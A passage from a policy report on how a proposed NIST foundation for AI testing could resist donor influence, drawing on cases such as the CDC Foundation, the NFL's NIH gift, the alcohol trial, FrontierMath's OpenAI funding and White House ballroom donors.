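Much of the EPIC Act's language comes from the earlier statutes, but the Act is weaker than some of them in places. The table compares the four on the points that most affect a donor's influence.

| Foundation | Industry seats | Recusal | Publication of donors | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST foundation (EPIC Act, proposed) | No minimum or maximum; companies are one of six groups to draw from | Officers, staff and board members may not deliberate on matters affecting their own, a relative's or a connected organisation's finances | Every year: names and any restrictions; no express duty to give amounts | Annual audit, open to the Commerce Secretary and the Government Accountability Office (GAO); one GAO evaluation within five years |
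| FNIH | None reserved; industry may fill seats meant for the general public | Similar rule for officers, staff and board members | Every year: names, amounts of money, descriptions of property, any restrictions | Annual audit, open to the health secretary and GAO |
| Reagan-Udall Foundation | Four of the original 14; no more than 30 percent if the board grows | Bylaws must apply the federal conflict-of-interest law to employees, fellows and trainees | Every year: sources and uses of funds, reported to Congress and the FDA | The same yearly accounting to Congress and the FDA |
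| Energy foundation (FESI) | None reserved; industry is one of several groups to draw from | Much the same rule as the EPIC Act | Every year: sources of support and any restrictions | Annual audit and a GAO evaluation within five years |

The EPIC Act's recusal rule is strict on paper. It bars "any participation" in deliberations on a matter that would "directly or predictably" affect the person's finances, whereas the rule for federal officials covers only effects that are both direct and predictable. The Act's rule also covers effects on a company with which the person is negotiating a job. A board member who works for an AI developer, for example, would have to leave the room while the board decided whether to fund a network intrusion test that will be run on the developer's models.

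Read literally, the bill's conflict-of-interest rule would cover almost everyone, because it sets no minimum holding. Anyone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the US stock market owns a little of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Federal officials have exemptions for small holdings and diversified funds. A NIST foundation would need something similar, but the bill leaves the board to write its own "recusal and waiver rules". The board would therefore decide how strictly to apply the rule to its own members, with no duty to tell anyone when it granted a waiver. Congress could fix this by setting the exemptions itself and requiring the foundation to publish each waiver, with the reason, before the vote it covers.

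The audits would be useful but narrow. A financial auditor checks that the foundation received and spent what its books record, and would have no reason to notice that nobody had funded a test of deceptive chatbots. The Commerce Secretary and GAO may examine all the foundation's papers, which could include letters from donors. But GAO must evaluate the foundation only once, within five years, judging how well it operates and achieves its mission. If that mission leaves out the public's safety, GAO could give a good report to a foundation that served developers well and neglected safety. A charter could direct GAO to compare the projects NIST asked for with those donors paid for every two years.

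### What binds the donors

Recusal applies to people inside the foundation. A developer with no employee on the board can call the executive director as often as it likes, because the bill places no duty on donors and does not require staff to record such contacts.

One clause on donors requires the foundation's bylaws to set "appropriate limits" on a donor's power to specify how the foundation uses a gift or who receives it, in nearly the same words as the 2007 law for the FDA's foundation. The board would decide what is appropriate without outside approval, and it could amend the limits when a large gift was at stake. A second clause provides that neither the bylaws nor the foundation's activities may "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of a government agency or programme. This is the strongest protection in the bill, because it covers appearances. A board could rely on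 it to refuse money from any company whose model NIST was testing. But the bill gives nobody outside the foundation a way to enforce the clause, and a board short of money could decide that a particular gift looked acceptable.

The bill doesn't limit one donor's share, so a foundation could raise $20 million in a year, $12 million of it from one developer, and still comply. It would have to name the developer in its annual report, since the bill makes no exception for anonymous gifts, but it would not clearly have to disclose the amount. The bill requires "the source, and a description of, all support", while the FNIH law requires the source and the amount of every gift of money. Adding the word "amount" to the bill would make clear that the foundation must disclose it.

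The reports would also arrive late. If the foundation used the federal fiscal year, a gift received on 1 October 2027 would fall in fiscal 2028, and the foundation would not have to disclose it until 1 February 2029, sixteen months later. A developer could pay for a test, put its model through it and release the model long before the public learned who had paid.

These rules only partly cover gifts of equipment. The foundation may accept property as well as money and pass it on to NIST, and the annual report must cover both. But the limits on donors' conditions apply only to "donated funds", so a company could give servers on condition that NIST used them for one kind of test. Computing time, engineers' labour and access to an unreleased model are harder to classify, because none of them is obviously "real or personal property". The foundation might accept all three without having to list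 them in its annual report. AI developers are likely to offer such help, so the charter should define a gift as anything of value.

### Control from the White House

These clauses concern donors, but in 2026 the more visible pressure on the government's AI testers came from politicians. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. That would be around April, when the centre hired a director and lost him within days.

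By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. No public explanation had appeared by the time of the Associated Press story, so it is unclear whether anyone suppressed a finding or a shrinking staff stopped writing. Critics told the news agency that officials might alter or mute results in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. It does need money, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also needs to reach the White House quickly if it finds a dangerous capability. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give its director the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, without putting the staff under White House supervision.

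Otherwise that bill would do little for the centre's independence. It would give the centre a legal basis, which FedScoop notes it lacks, so a Secretary could no longer close it by order. But the Secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The director "may" publish an evaluation and must consult AI developers before publishing any standard. Information that a developer supplies would stay secret unless the developer agreed to its release, and the silence of 2026 would be lawful under these rules.

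Appointment by an agency head protects the centre very little, because the official who appoints can also dismiss. It would protect a foundation better, because the Secretary would choose only the first board, and the EPIC Act gives him no power to remove its members or pick their successors. Since the foundation would not be a federal agency, the Supreme Court's June decision on the president's control of agencies would not apply to its directors. A hostile Secretary could still withhold the yearly transfer, refuse office space and decline the foundation's gifts, which NIST "may" accept but does not have to. However, a board that chooses its own successors has nobody outside to correct it if it starts to favour its donors.

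Private money would help the centre pay for things such as computing power and better-paid specialists. It would not give the centre a permanent director or change who supervises the staff, and the same officials would decide how to use any gift NIST accepted. Money from developers might even make matters worse. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and if it also became a large donor, the centre would get part of its budget from a company whose models it tests. That company could also refuse to release the information behind an unwelcome result.

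A foundation could do more good by paying universities or independent laboratories to run some tests outside the government and publish the results themselves, whatever the White House preferred. The EPIC Act permits this, because the foundation may support research on benchmarks without passing the money through NIST, but it does not require anyone to publish the results. The charter could require the foundation to publish every evaluation it pays for by a date fixed before the work begins, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. The foundation would have to get the developer's written consent to publication before the first test, so that the developer could not block it later.

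## Deciding which donors to accept and what to disclose

A charter can limit what a foundation does with gifts, but its staff still have to decide whether to accept each one. The EPIC Act would require a NIST foundation to publish its donors' names once a year and would leave most other rules on gifts to the board. For each offer, the staff need to identify the donor first, because they can't check the interests of a donor they can't identify. They then need to find out what the donor has at stake in NIST's decisions and what the money is for before deciding what to disclose to the public.

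### Screening a donor

A donor's name may not show who is behind a gift. The companies and wealthy supporters paying for President Trump's White House ballroom include an entity called RHI II LLC, which put up $10 million (Ewall-Wice, 2026, *Trump’s Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked*). At least one other donor used a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the giver recommends grants. A foundation therefore has to ask who controls the money and count a subsidiary's gifts with its parent's. The CDC Foundation, for example, took money from both Roche and Genentech, which Roche owns.

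The Interior Department, which runs the national parks, checks what donors have at stake. Donors state on the Bureau of Land Management's *Donor Certification Form* whether they are in litigation with the department or seeking business from it. A yes may lead to further review but does not mean the donation will be refused. National Park Service staff also search federal contract records, a list of firms barred from government business, and the news. They then ask the managers of several offices, including contracting and commercial services, to review the names.

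NIST could copy most of this. Its form would cover whether the government's AI testing centre is testing the donor's models, whether NIST is drafting a standard for the donor's products, and whether the donor wants federal contracts that depend on either. But NIST should not circulate donors' names among its offices, because the AI testers would then learn who was offering money. The screeners could instead check a register of current tests and draft standards.

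Deciding how large a stake is too large is harder. According to a letter to the Park Service from House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026), the agency has its partners judge a gift as a reasonable person who knew the facts would. The gift must not let the donor obtain special treatment, or appear to. By that standard, a NIST foundation would probably have to refuse gifts from every leading AI developer, since the government tests their models. A board could reasonably choose to do that, but if it wanted developers' money for some purposes, it would need a more precise rule, because staff who are short of money can interpret a broad one too leniently.

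FAS proposes that a NIST foundation tell donors that gifts will not result in a focus on specific projects. Donors would also have to declare any interest in the projects they would like to fund, and the foundation could not list them as anonymous. The declaration and the ban on anonymity would cost the foundation little in donations, but the promise about projects would cost it more because it rules out restricted gifts. The promise also fits badly with the declaration, since a donor that names a project it would like to fund is asking for a specific focus.

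### Hepatitis C tests and flu drugs

In 2015 the CDC's recommendations still carried a disclaimer that the agency "does not accept commercial support". That May, Lenzer (2015) reported in an investigation for the medical journal BMJ that companies had supplied $12 million of the $52 million the CDC Foundation raised in fiscal 2014. The CDC itself received $16 million in restricted gifts that year, some of it through the foundation.

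Lenzer's main example was hepatitis C, a viral liver infection. In 2010 the CDC and its foundation formed the Viral Hepatitis Action Coalition to support research and promote wider testing and treatment. By 2015 industry had given the coalition more than $26 million through the foundation. The coalition's corporate members included Abbott, AbbVie, Gilead, Janssen and Merck, all of which made tests or treatments for the infection. Genentech, which also sold such products, gave the foundation $600,000 in 2012 for work on hepatitis testing and treatment.

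In August 2012 the CDC recommended a hepatitis C test for everyone born from 1945 to 1965. People who tested positive might later take drugs such as sofosbuvir, which cost more than $84,000 a course. The coalition's members were competitors, but they all stood to gain customers from wider screening, so their rivalry did nothing to balance the advice.

It is much less clear that the money changed the recommendation. Nine of the 34 outside experts who wrote and reviewed it declared financial ties to the manufacturers, but the CDC let all nine take part, so the disclosures did not affect who made the decision. The CDC told Lenzer that the experts had acted as individuals and that their ties were not directly related to the task. Some scientists disputed the case for testing a whole generation. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of medical experts, recommended the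 same screening in 2013 and extended it to most adults in 2020. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the donors had a motive, but nobody has shown that the policy moved away from the public interest.

The patient group NATAP reprinted Lenzer's article with a rebuttal. NATAP's *CDC Hepatitis C section Under Fire* blames the White House and Congress for giving the CDC's hepatitis programme only $31 million, and argues that without the foundation the programme could have done nothing. If the $26 million arrived evenly over five years, it added about a sixth to that budget, so NATAP exaggerates. NATAP is more persuasive about the harm of refusing the money, since by its estimate three quarters of infected people did not know they had a disease that the new drugs could cure.

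Roche, which makes the antiviral drug Tamiflu, gave a far smaller gift of $193,000 through the foundation for the CDC's "Take 3" flu campaign, MinnPost (2015) reported. The campaign's third step was to take antiviral drugs if a doctor prescribed them. When critics objected to the gift, the CDC posted an article that defended the drugs and described one of the analyses it cited as "independent", although Roche had sponsored the work and all four authors had ties to companies that profited from Tamiflu. The article did not mention Cochrane's review of the drug. The CDC explained to Lenzer that Cochrane had left out uncontrolled observational studies, which can help where trials are lacking.

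The Food and Drug Administration had warned Roche not to claim that Tamiflu reduced pneumonia or deaths, because the company had never supplied the evidence. The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, still told the public that the drug could "save your life", since the law that kept Roche from making that claim did not apply to him. He may well have believed it before Roche paid anything, but a donor can benefit from spreading an existing message even if the gift changes no one's mind. An AI developer could do the same by paying to publicise a NIST test that its models already pass.

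Lenzer's third case concerned an epidemic of kidney disease among sugar workers in Central America, which had killed more than 20,000 people. The sugar industry was paying $1.7 million for studies of the disease, and the CDC Foundation was administering the money. Daniel Brooks of Boston University, who was to lead the research, said that the CDC's involvement put a firewall between donors and researchers. Jerome Hoffman, an expert on research methods at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the research questions. He thought that looking for genetic and biological markers would not protect the workers, whose employers could change their exposure to heat and pesticides. A firewall between donors and researchers does not help much if the donors were already happy with the research questions.

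### Coca-Cola's gifts and its e-mails

Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation more than $1 million between 2010 and 2015, mainly for preventing noncommunicable diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. The foundation's reports also list gifts in 2016 and 2017, which the company's own transparency website omitted. These figures come from *Public Meets Private* (Maani Hessari, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019), a *Milbank Quarterly* study of e-mails between the company and the CDC.

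The researchers filed ten freedom-of-information requests in 2016 and 2017. Three of them produced 86 e-mails on 295 pages. The CDC withheld another 105 pages, nearly all as confidential business information. Three requests were still pending two years later. They found some exchanges with a CDC official only because Louisiana State University had copies and released them under state law.

In the e-mails, current and former Coca-Cola executives arrange meetings with CDC officials, send them company-funded research on sugary drinks and diabetes, and ask for help opposing limits on those drinks. In June 2015 Alex Malaspina, a former senior vice president, asked Barbara Bowman, who ran the CDC's heart disease and stroke division, how to open a conversation with the World Health Organization, whose head had just backed restrictions on full-sugar soft drinks. Bowman replied the same day with several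 possible go-betweens, including people around Bill Gates. She resigned in 2016 after the press published some of their correspondence. In another exchange, a CDC division director told Coca-Cola that a colleague wanted to work there, and the company's chief science officer offered to circulate the colleague's CV.

None of the e-mails that Maani Hessari and colleagues quote contains an offer of a gift in return for a favour. They acknowledge that they could read only what the CDC released, and one of them, Gary Ruskin, co-directs U.S. Right to Know, which investigates the food industry. The e-mails are good evidence of access, but the foundation played only a small part in that access. CDC staff visited Coca-Cola's headquarters partly to hear about the company's collaborations with the foundation. But Bowman and Malaspina wrote to each other as old friends, and a screener who looked only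 at gifts would have missed their relationship.

Frieden replied to the BMJ that partnerships let the CDC "do more, faster" and that it looked closely at possible conflicts before accepting outside donations. The foundation's website also mentioned processes to guard against conflicts of interest. Under a 2007 memorandum, the CDC was to refuse gifts, including those made through the foundation, if they could compromise the integrity of a programme. In 2014 it adopted principles that ruled out partners whose products worsen illness or death "when used as directed". A cigarette company plainly fails that test, and a maker of sugary drinks arguably does too. But the principles were for CDC staff, and the foundation, a separate body, continued to take Coca-Cola's money.

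The foundation for NIST would need a rule that binds the foundation itself and depends on facts a screener can look up. For example, it could refuse money for AI testing from any company whose models the government has tested in the past two years or has agreed to test. Staff would find that rule harder to reinterpret than a ban on donations linked to harmful products or threats to integrity.

### The opioid money that NIH refused

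In 2018 NIH was planning a research programme on pain and addiction, the HEAL Initiative, to which the government and drug companies would each contribute about $200 million (Williams, *NIH Won’t Use Industry Money for Opioid Research Initiative*). Some of the companies made opioids. NIH asked a working group of outside advisers about the ethical limits on taking such companies' resources (NIH, 2018), and in March the group recommended using federal money alone.

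NIH's director, Francis Collins, disagreed at first. On 13 April he argued that the crisis was "beyond the scope of any one organization or sector" and that drug companies should contribute, according to BioCentury's *Collins responds to criticism of HEAL Initiative*. Within a week NIH announced that taxpayers would pay for all of it.

NIH's reason was that the companies were facing lawsuits over their role in the opioid crisis and their involvement could taint how people saw the research, according to a report by the health news site STAT, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2018). NIH did not have to show that a company would distort a study. The same reason is easy to apply to other donors, since anyone can look up whether a company is a defendant.

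NIH gave up about $200 million, half the planned total, when it refused the donations. It could afford to because Congress had just given it a large increase for opioid research, but NIST's AI centre cannot count on similar help. Nobody has measured what the extra money would have achieved. If it would have brought a non-addictive painkiller to patients a year sooner, the refusal deprived the public of benefits worth much more than $200 million.

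NIH kept some of the expertise it might have lost by setting up a committee that included experts in drug and device development, bioethicists and patients' representatives, according to its *New committee to help guide HEAL Initiative efforts* (2019). Advisers from industry can still be biased, but they can't threaten to take the programme's budget away. In December 2018, after the scandal over a drinking trial partly funded by alcohol companies, NIH also decided to evaluate all private donations to its research projects, as KFF Health News' *Rocked By Alcohol-Industry Ethics Scandal, NIH To Evaluate All Private Donations* (2018) reported.

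### Who paid for FrontierMath

A foundation that doesn't want to refuse a gift usually promises to disclose it, but the timing of the disclosure matters. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write the problems without telling them that the money came from OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would score. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025.

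Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, a "holdout" set whose solutions Epoch kept back to check OpenAI's scores. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the questions, and a reader of the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. Before announcing the benchmark, Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but it got permission only in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score.

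OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But a company that has the questions and answers can benefit without training on them, for example by privately testing several versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and keeping the best. In January 2025 outsiders could not rule this out, because the holdout set was unfinished. Epoch's project lead believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

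Even a finished set of 50 questions is a rough check. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would score between about 13 and 37 percent on a random 50 of them 95 times in 100. Only a large gap between the score on the 50 questions and the company's own score would be a reason for suspicion.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. Our World in Data, which charts the benchmark's scores, now tells readers that OpenAI, whose GPT models are among those tested, paid for FrontierMath. That helps readers, but it came too late for the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused the work or asked for better terms. A NIST foundation should name the funder to everyone it asks to build a test before they agree, and should reject any gift agreement that lets the donor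 decide when the foundation may disclose the donor's name.

### The ballroom donations

Some donors to the White House ballroom expected to stay anonymous permanently, unlike Epoch's funder, which was undisclosed for weeks. The project, which officials have put at about $400 million, collects private money through the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit partner of the National Park Service. CBS News' *Contract reveals fundraising deal for financing Trump's East Wing overhaul* describes the agreement, signed in October 2025, under which the White House finds the donors and tells the Trust which of them want anonymity. The Trust keeps 2.5 percent of the first $200 million and 2 percent of anything above that. The government released the agreement in April 2026, only after an advocacy group sued for it, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Finally Discloses White House Ballroom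 Funding Contract*.

For gifts above $25,000, the Trust has to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the donor is in litigation involving the Interior Department or wants business or a permit from the Park Service. It does not have to look into the donor's dealings with the rest of the government. Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on the Commerce Department's export controls, could easily pass this check.

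House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, who oppose the project, listed the ways the agreement departs from Park Service practice, and the table gives the main ones. The threshold for corporate gifts comes from the National Park Service's *Implementation of Amendment to Section 5.4 of Director's Order 21*.

| Subject | Usual Park Service practice | Ballroom agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of large gifts | The Park Service itself reviews corporate gifts of $500,000 or more | The Trust vets every gift, whatever its size |
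| Rules for accepting gifts | The agreement includes the partner's gift acceptance policy | No such section |
| Audit | A partner that raises $1 million or more in a year has a financial audit and sends the Park Service a copy | No such clause |
| Planning | A yearly work plan, and a feasibility study for projects of $1 million or more | Neither |
| Alcohol and tobacco companies | Generally barred from fundraising that the Park Service authorises | Allowed to give |
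| Foreign donors | Not covered in the Democrats' comparison | Barred, but a separate clause protects any donor who wants anonymity |

The tobacco clause had a practical effect, since the cigarette company Altria gave $5 million. But the anonymity provisions are the most troubling. A donor may be anonymous to the public, and perhaps even to the Trust's screeners, but the White House staff who recruited it would know its identity. This would hide the gift from people who might object to it, but not from officials who could do the donor a favour. The Park Service's ordinary rules have a similar weakness, because they exempt anonymous gifts from its donor review.

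The Trust for the National Mall told Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues that it only accepts and manages the money (*Response to January 13, 2026 Correspondence*, 2026). It denied any part in soliciting donors and said that it follows Park Service rules. It also noted, correctly, that tax regulations let charities leave donors' names out of the public version of their annual filings. A foundation's ordinary tax return therefore will not show the public who paid.

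The Trust's next filing confirmed this. It showed that ten donors, whom it did not name, had given more than half of the $300 million raised for the ballroom and other Trump projects in Washington, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Trust Hides Names of Trump Ballroom Donors* (Political Wire, 2026). Three days later, on 15 October 2026, the Washington Post published a leaked fundraising spreadsheet listing 67 donations of $10,000 or more, worth $333 million in total (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says*).

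Nvidia and Apple had each committed $25 million, the largest amount on the list. Google's $22 million came from settling Trump's lawsuit against YouTube. Microsoft and Palantir gave $10 million each, and Amazon and Meta $5 million each. *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from the campaign group the Tech Oversight Project, puts the technology industry's share at more than $126 million, or 38 percent. Donors who had asked for anonymity gave at least $77 million. Some of these sums are pledges that donors are paying in instalments.

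The White House had named 37 donors to Trump's ballroom a year earlier, but it gave no amounts and left out Nvidia, which may have committed later or asked for privacy. About half the money came from companies that held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026).

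None of this proves that a gift bought a decision. Nvidia told Reuters its support for the country was independent of any business interests. A White House spokesman, Davis Ingle, said that the people alleging conflicts of interest would also complain if taxpayers were paying. The hardest entry to judge is a pledge of $2.5 million from the daughter of a Venezuelan banker. Ewall-Wice reported that she paid a first instalment of $835,000 in October 2025, that Trump pardoned her father the following January, and that her second instalment was due in October 2026. The timing justifies asking questions, but a list of donors could not show whether the pledge was connected to the pardon.

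Google, Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, account for $52 million of the ballroom money, about five times what Congress allowed NIST's AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. Even the best rules at a NIST foundation would not have revealed this money, because it went elsewhere, and they would not have covered election spending either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterms. Some of those groups do not disclose their donors.

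A NIST foundation could partly fill this gap by using its screening form to ask each company for its political spending and its gifts to any body connected with the federal government over the previous two years, and then publishing the answers. Some companies would choose not to donate rather than complete the form, but the foundation could not have judged their gifts properly without this information.

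### What disclosure leaves in place

Publishing gifts lets journalists compare the dates of gifts with the dates of decisions, as Lenzer did with hepatitis C, and lets rival companies challenge tests that a competitor paid for. It may also deter a company from offering a gift it would be embarrassed to explain. Outsiders need to know each gift's amount, purpose and conditions, and what business the donor has before the agency, early enough to object. A foundation could therefore publish each gift agreement within 30 days of signing it, and always before the work begins.

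Prompt disclosure does not make an agency or its foundation less dependent on the donor's next gift. It may also attract more gifts made for the wrong reason, since a company that sees its rivals on a published list may conclude that officials expect it to give too.

Readers who know about a gift also can't tell how far to discount the results it paid for. Knowing that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, for example, doesn't let them work out what o3's score should have been. Epoch could find out by running o3 on questions whose answers OpenAI had never seen. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable safeguard for gifts that pay for measurements, as long as someone independent can repeat the measurements.

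Nobody can recheck pass marks and public recommendations that way, so for these a foundation should do as NIH did and refuse money from the companies that the decision will affect. The CDC Foundation would have lost 23 percent of its fiscal 2014 income by refusing all corporate gifts, and less by refusing only those that touched on the CDC's advice. A NIST foundation would probably lose a larger share, because AI developers have more reason than most philanthropies to take an interest in its work.

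## Keeping donors and agency staff from steering research projects

A foundation that accepts money from an interested donor must still keep the donor out of the work. FNIH had rules for this in two cases that went badly wrong. In 2015 the National Football League objected when NIH chose a critic of the league to lead a study that the league's gift was expected to fund. NIH made the award anyway and funded the study itself. The same year, FNIH received a proposal to raise money from alcohol companies for a trial of moderate drinking. Nobody told the foundation that staff at NIH's alcohol institute had already been discussing the trial with the industry for nearly two years. NIH cancelled the trial in 2018, after it had used nearly $16 million.

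### The football league's gift

In 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau, the NFL announced a $30 million donation to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for brain research, according to WGBH (2017). The league called the gift unrestricted. The research agreement gave the league no role in choosing grant recipients, as Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later pointed out. NIH would pick the research teams through its usual peer review, and the Foundation for the NIH (FNIH) would deal with the donor.

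But in July 2017, almost five years after the $30 million gift was announced, the league had still not paid $18 million of it, according to a Washington Post report cited by Bleacher Report. ESPN put the unspent part at $16 million. The figures may differ because the Post counted money the league had not paid, while ESPN counted money NIH had not used.

This helps explain a dispute over whether the league had a veto. 6abc's *NFL health officials confronted NIH about researcher selection* reports that a senior NIH official told ESPN the league could veto projects it might fund, while the league and FNIH said the donation came with no strings attached. Both accounts could be roughly right. The league had no vote on who received a grant, but a donor that pays for projects one at a time can decline to pay for the next one.

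By 2015 NIH was ready to fund a seven-year, $16 million study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease that pathologists had found in dozens of deceased NFL players. It chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league and opposed its legal settlement with former players over concussions.

Before NIH announced the award, the league's medical adviser, Elliot Pellman, wrote to the head of FNIH to question whether the Boston group could be impartial and to ask her to slow the process down. League physicians also raised their objections with Walter Koroshetz, director of the NIH institute for neurological disorders. FNIH was supposed to stand between the donor and the agency. Its staff could have replied that the agreement ruled out discussing who should get the grant, and reported the approach to NIH's ethics officials. Instead, the league's complaint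 reached the people who were about to make the award.

One of those physicians, Richard Ellenbogen, had belonged to a group that applied for the same grant and lost. The committee's Democratic staff, who published their investigation in May 2016, cited him as a leading example of a conflict between advising the league and doing research. They concluded that the league had improperly tried to influence the selection, and that FNIH had not done its job as an intermediary. They rejected the league's explanation that the Boston study was not the long-term kind it had asked for. They credited NIH's leaders with protecting the integrity of the review.

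The league rejected these allegations in a reply that NBC Sports' *NFL’s response to Congressional report regarding NIH study* printed in full. It had already told Fortune (2015) that it had not pulled its funding and that NIH made all the funding decisions. FNIH supported part of that account, saying that the league had been willing to contribute and that the study would be fully funded without the league. Ellenbogen and three other physicians on the league's head-injury committee published their own defence, which Becker's Spine Review summarised. They denied any part in NIH's decision and wrote that they had expressed their views because the review process had irregularities and the league had an ethical reason to speak up. They also noted that only the congressional committee's minority staff had written the report. According to WSVN, Republican members asked the inspector general to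 review the matter and suggested that NIH may have contributed to the breakdown.

The physicians admit that the contact took place but defend it as proper. A donor can have real information about a biased reviewer, and an agency would be foolish to refuse to hear it. But the league could have complained in writing to an NIH official with no role in the award, and NIH could have published the complaint and its answer afterwards. Instead, the league privately approached the officials handling the grant when it had yet to pay most of its gift, which put pressure on them even if every criticism of the review was correct.

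### Why the Boston award survived

The award survived because NIH made the decision and could afford to pay without the league's money. The award was $16 million over seven years, or about $2.3 million a year, and NIH's 2015 budget was about $30 billion, so NIH could cover it without cancelling anything important.

NIST's AI testing centre could not have done the same, since a study costing $2.3 million a year would have taken almost a quarter of its $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2024. Even if the centre's director had resisted a donor as firmly as NIH's leaders did, the centre might still have had to drop the project. A rule that keeps donors out of project selection protects a small agency only if the agency has enough money of its own to fund the projects.

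The dispute also cost the public money, because the $16 million that NIH spent on Stern's team was no longer available for other research and more than half of the league's gift went unused. NIH let the agreement expire on 31 August 2017. It told reporters that it would look favourably on a simple donation for sports medicine if the terms gave it broad latitude to choose projects, The Daily Beast reported. The league instead prepared to run its own brain research (Chiari, 2017, *NFL to Conduct Own CTE, Brain Research; Partnership with NIH Ends*). Apart from bad publicity, the league suffered no penalty for trying to block the award, and it no longer had to pay for research by scientists it had not chosen.

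### How the drinking trial was planned

For decades, many studies found that moderate drinkers had less heart disease than either abstainers or heavy drinkers. On a graph of deaths against drinking, this pattern produces a J-shaped curve. Critics replied that many abstainers are former drinkers who stopped because they were ill, which would make moderate drinkers look healthier. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history in the *Milbank Quarterly*, traces this dispute from 1974 and explains why the alcohol institute wanted a randomised trial. Such a trial would assign people at random to drink or abstain, so the two groups would start out equally healthy. Similar observational studies had led researchers to believe that hormone therapy protected women's hearts, until a trial showed the opposite.

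The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial asked a good question, but trouble began with the search for money. In 2013 two researchers approached Diageo, one of the world's largest spirits producers. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) uses e-mails released by NIH to reconstruct what followed. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and then an industry body, the International Center for Alcohol Policies, collected comments from other producers. Officials from the institute joined the discussions, some of which took place over drinks and meals.

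NIH staff were not allowed to solicit gifts, and the advocacy group Public Citizen points to an e-mail showing that staff at the institute knew this. The staff also thought the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money. A ban on soliciting depends on someone outside the office noticing a breach, and nobody noticed this one for years.

To persuade alcohol companies to fund the trial, NIH officials told executives that it could provide the evidence required "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet", according to BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018). The executives wanted assurances that the institute would have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. The companies could have paid for a trial themselves, but funding it through NIH would also give them the benefit of the agency's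 reputation.

Their questions covered nearly every part of the design. Mitchell and colleagues list fourteen topics, including the number of participants, how closely to monitor safety, whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. One researcher reassured the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe", which assumed a result the trial was meant to test.

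The institute then had to write a funding call, the public notice inviting scientists to apply for a grant. Two or three researchers, who later led the trial, commented on its structure and content while officials were drafting it. The institute did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where rival scientists might have objected. An NIH working group later concluded that staff had effectively steered the money to an investigator they had already chosen.

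According to Scientific American, the proposal that FNIH received in 2015 did not mention the earlier meetings with the industry. FNIH was supposed to find donors and keep them away from the study, but the companies had already heard about it in detail and commented on it. On FNIH's form, staff had to state whether they had identified potential donors, but did not have to give details of their earlier dealings with them. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018) reported the working group's finding that several staff members had hidden key facts from FNIH and from colleagues at their own institute.

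Five companies, Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard, pledged $67.7 million, and the institute committed $20 million. The companies were providing 77 percent of the committed money and about two thirds of the estimated $100 million cost. When the New York Times reported on the funding in July 2017, the institute's director, George Koob, said the donors had "no leverage whatsoever" and no input into the study. That may have been accurate about the terms of the gift. NIH's later reviews found nothing wrong with the memorandum between the agency and the foundation, but it could not undo the influence the companies had gained before FNIH was involved.

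### How the design could find a benefit and miss the harm

The researchers planned to recruit about 7,800 people aged 50 or older at raised risk of heart disease. They would ask half to have one drink a day (about 15 grams of alcohol) and the rest to abstain, for an average of six years, according to the registry record reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*.

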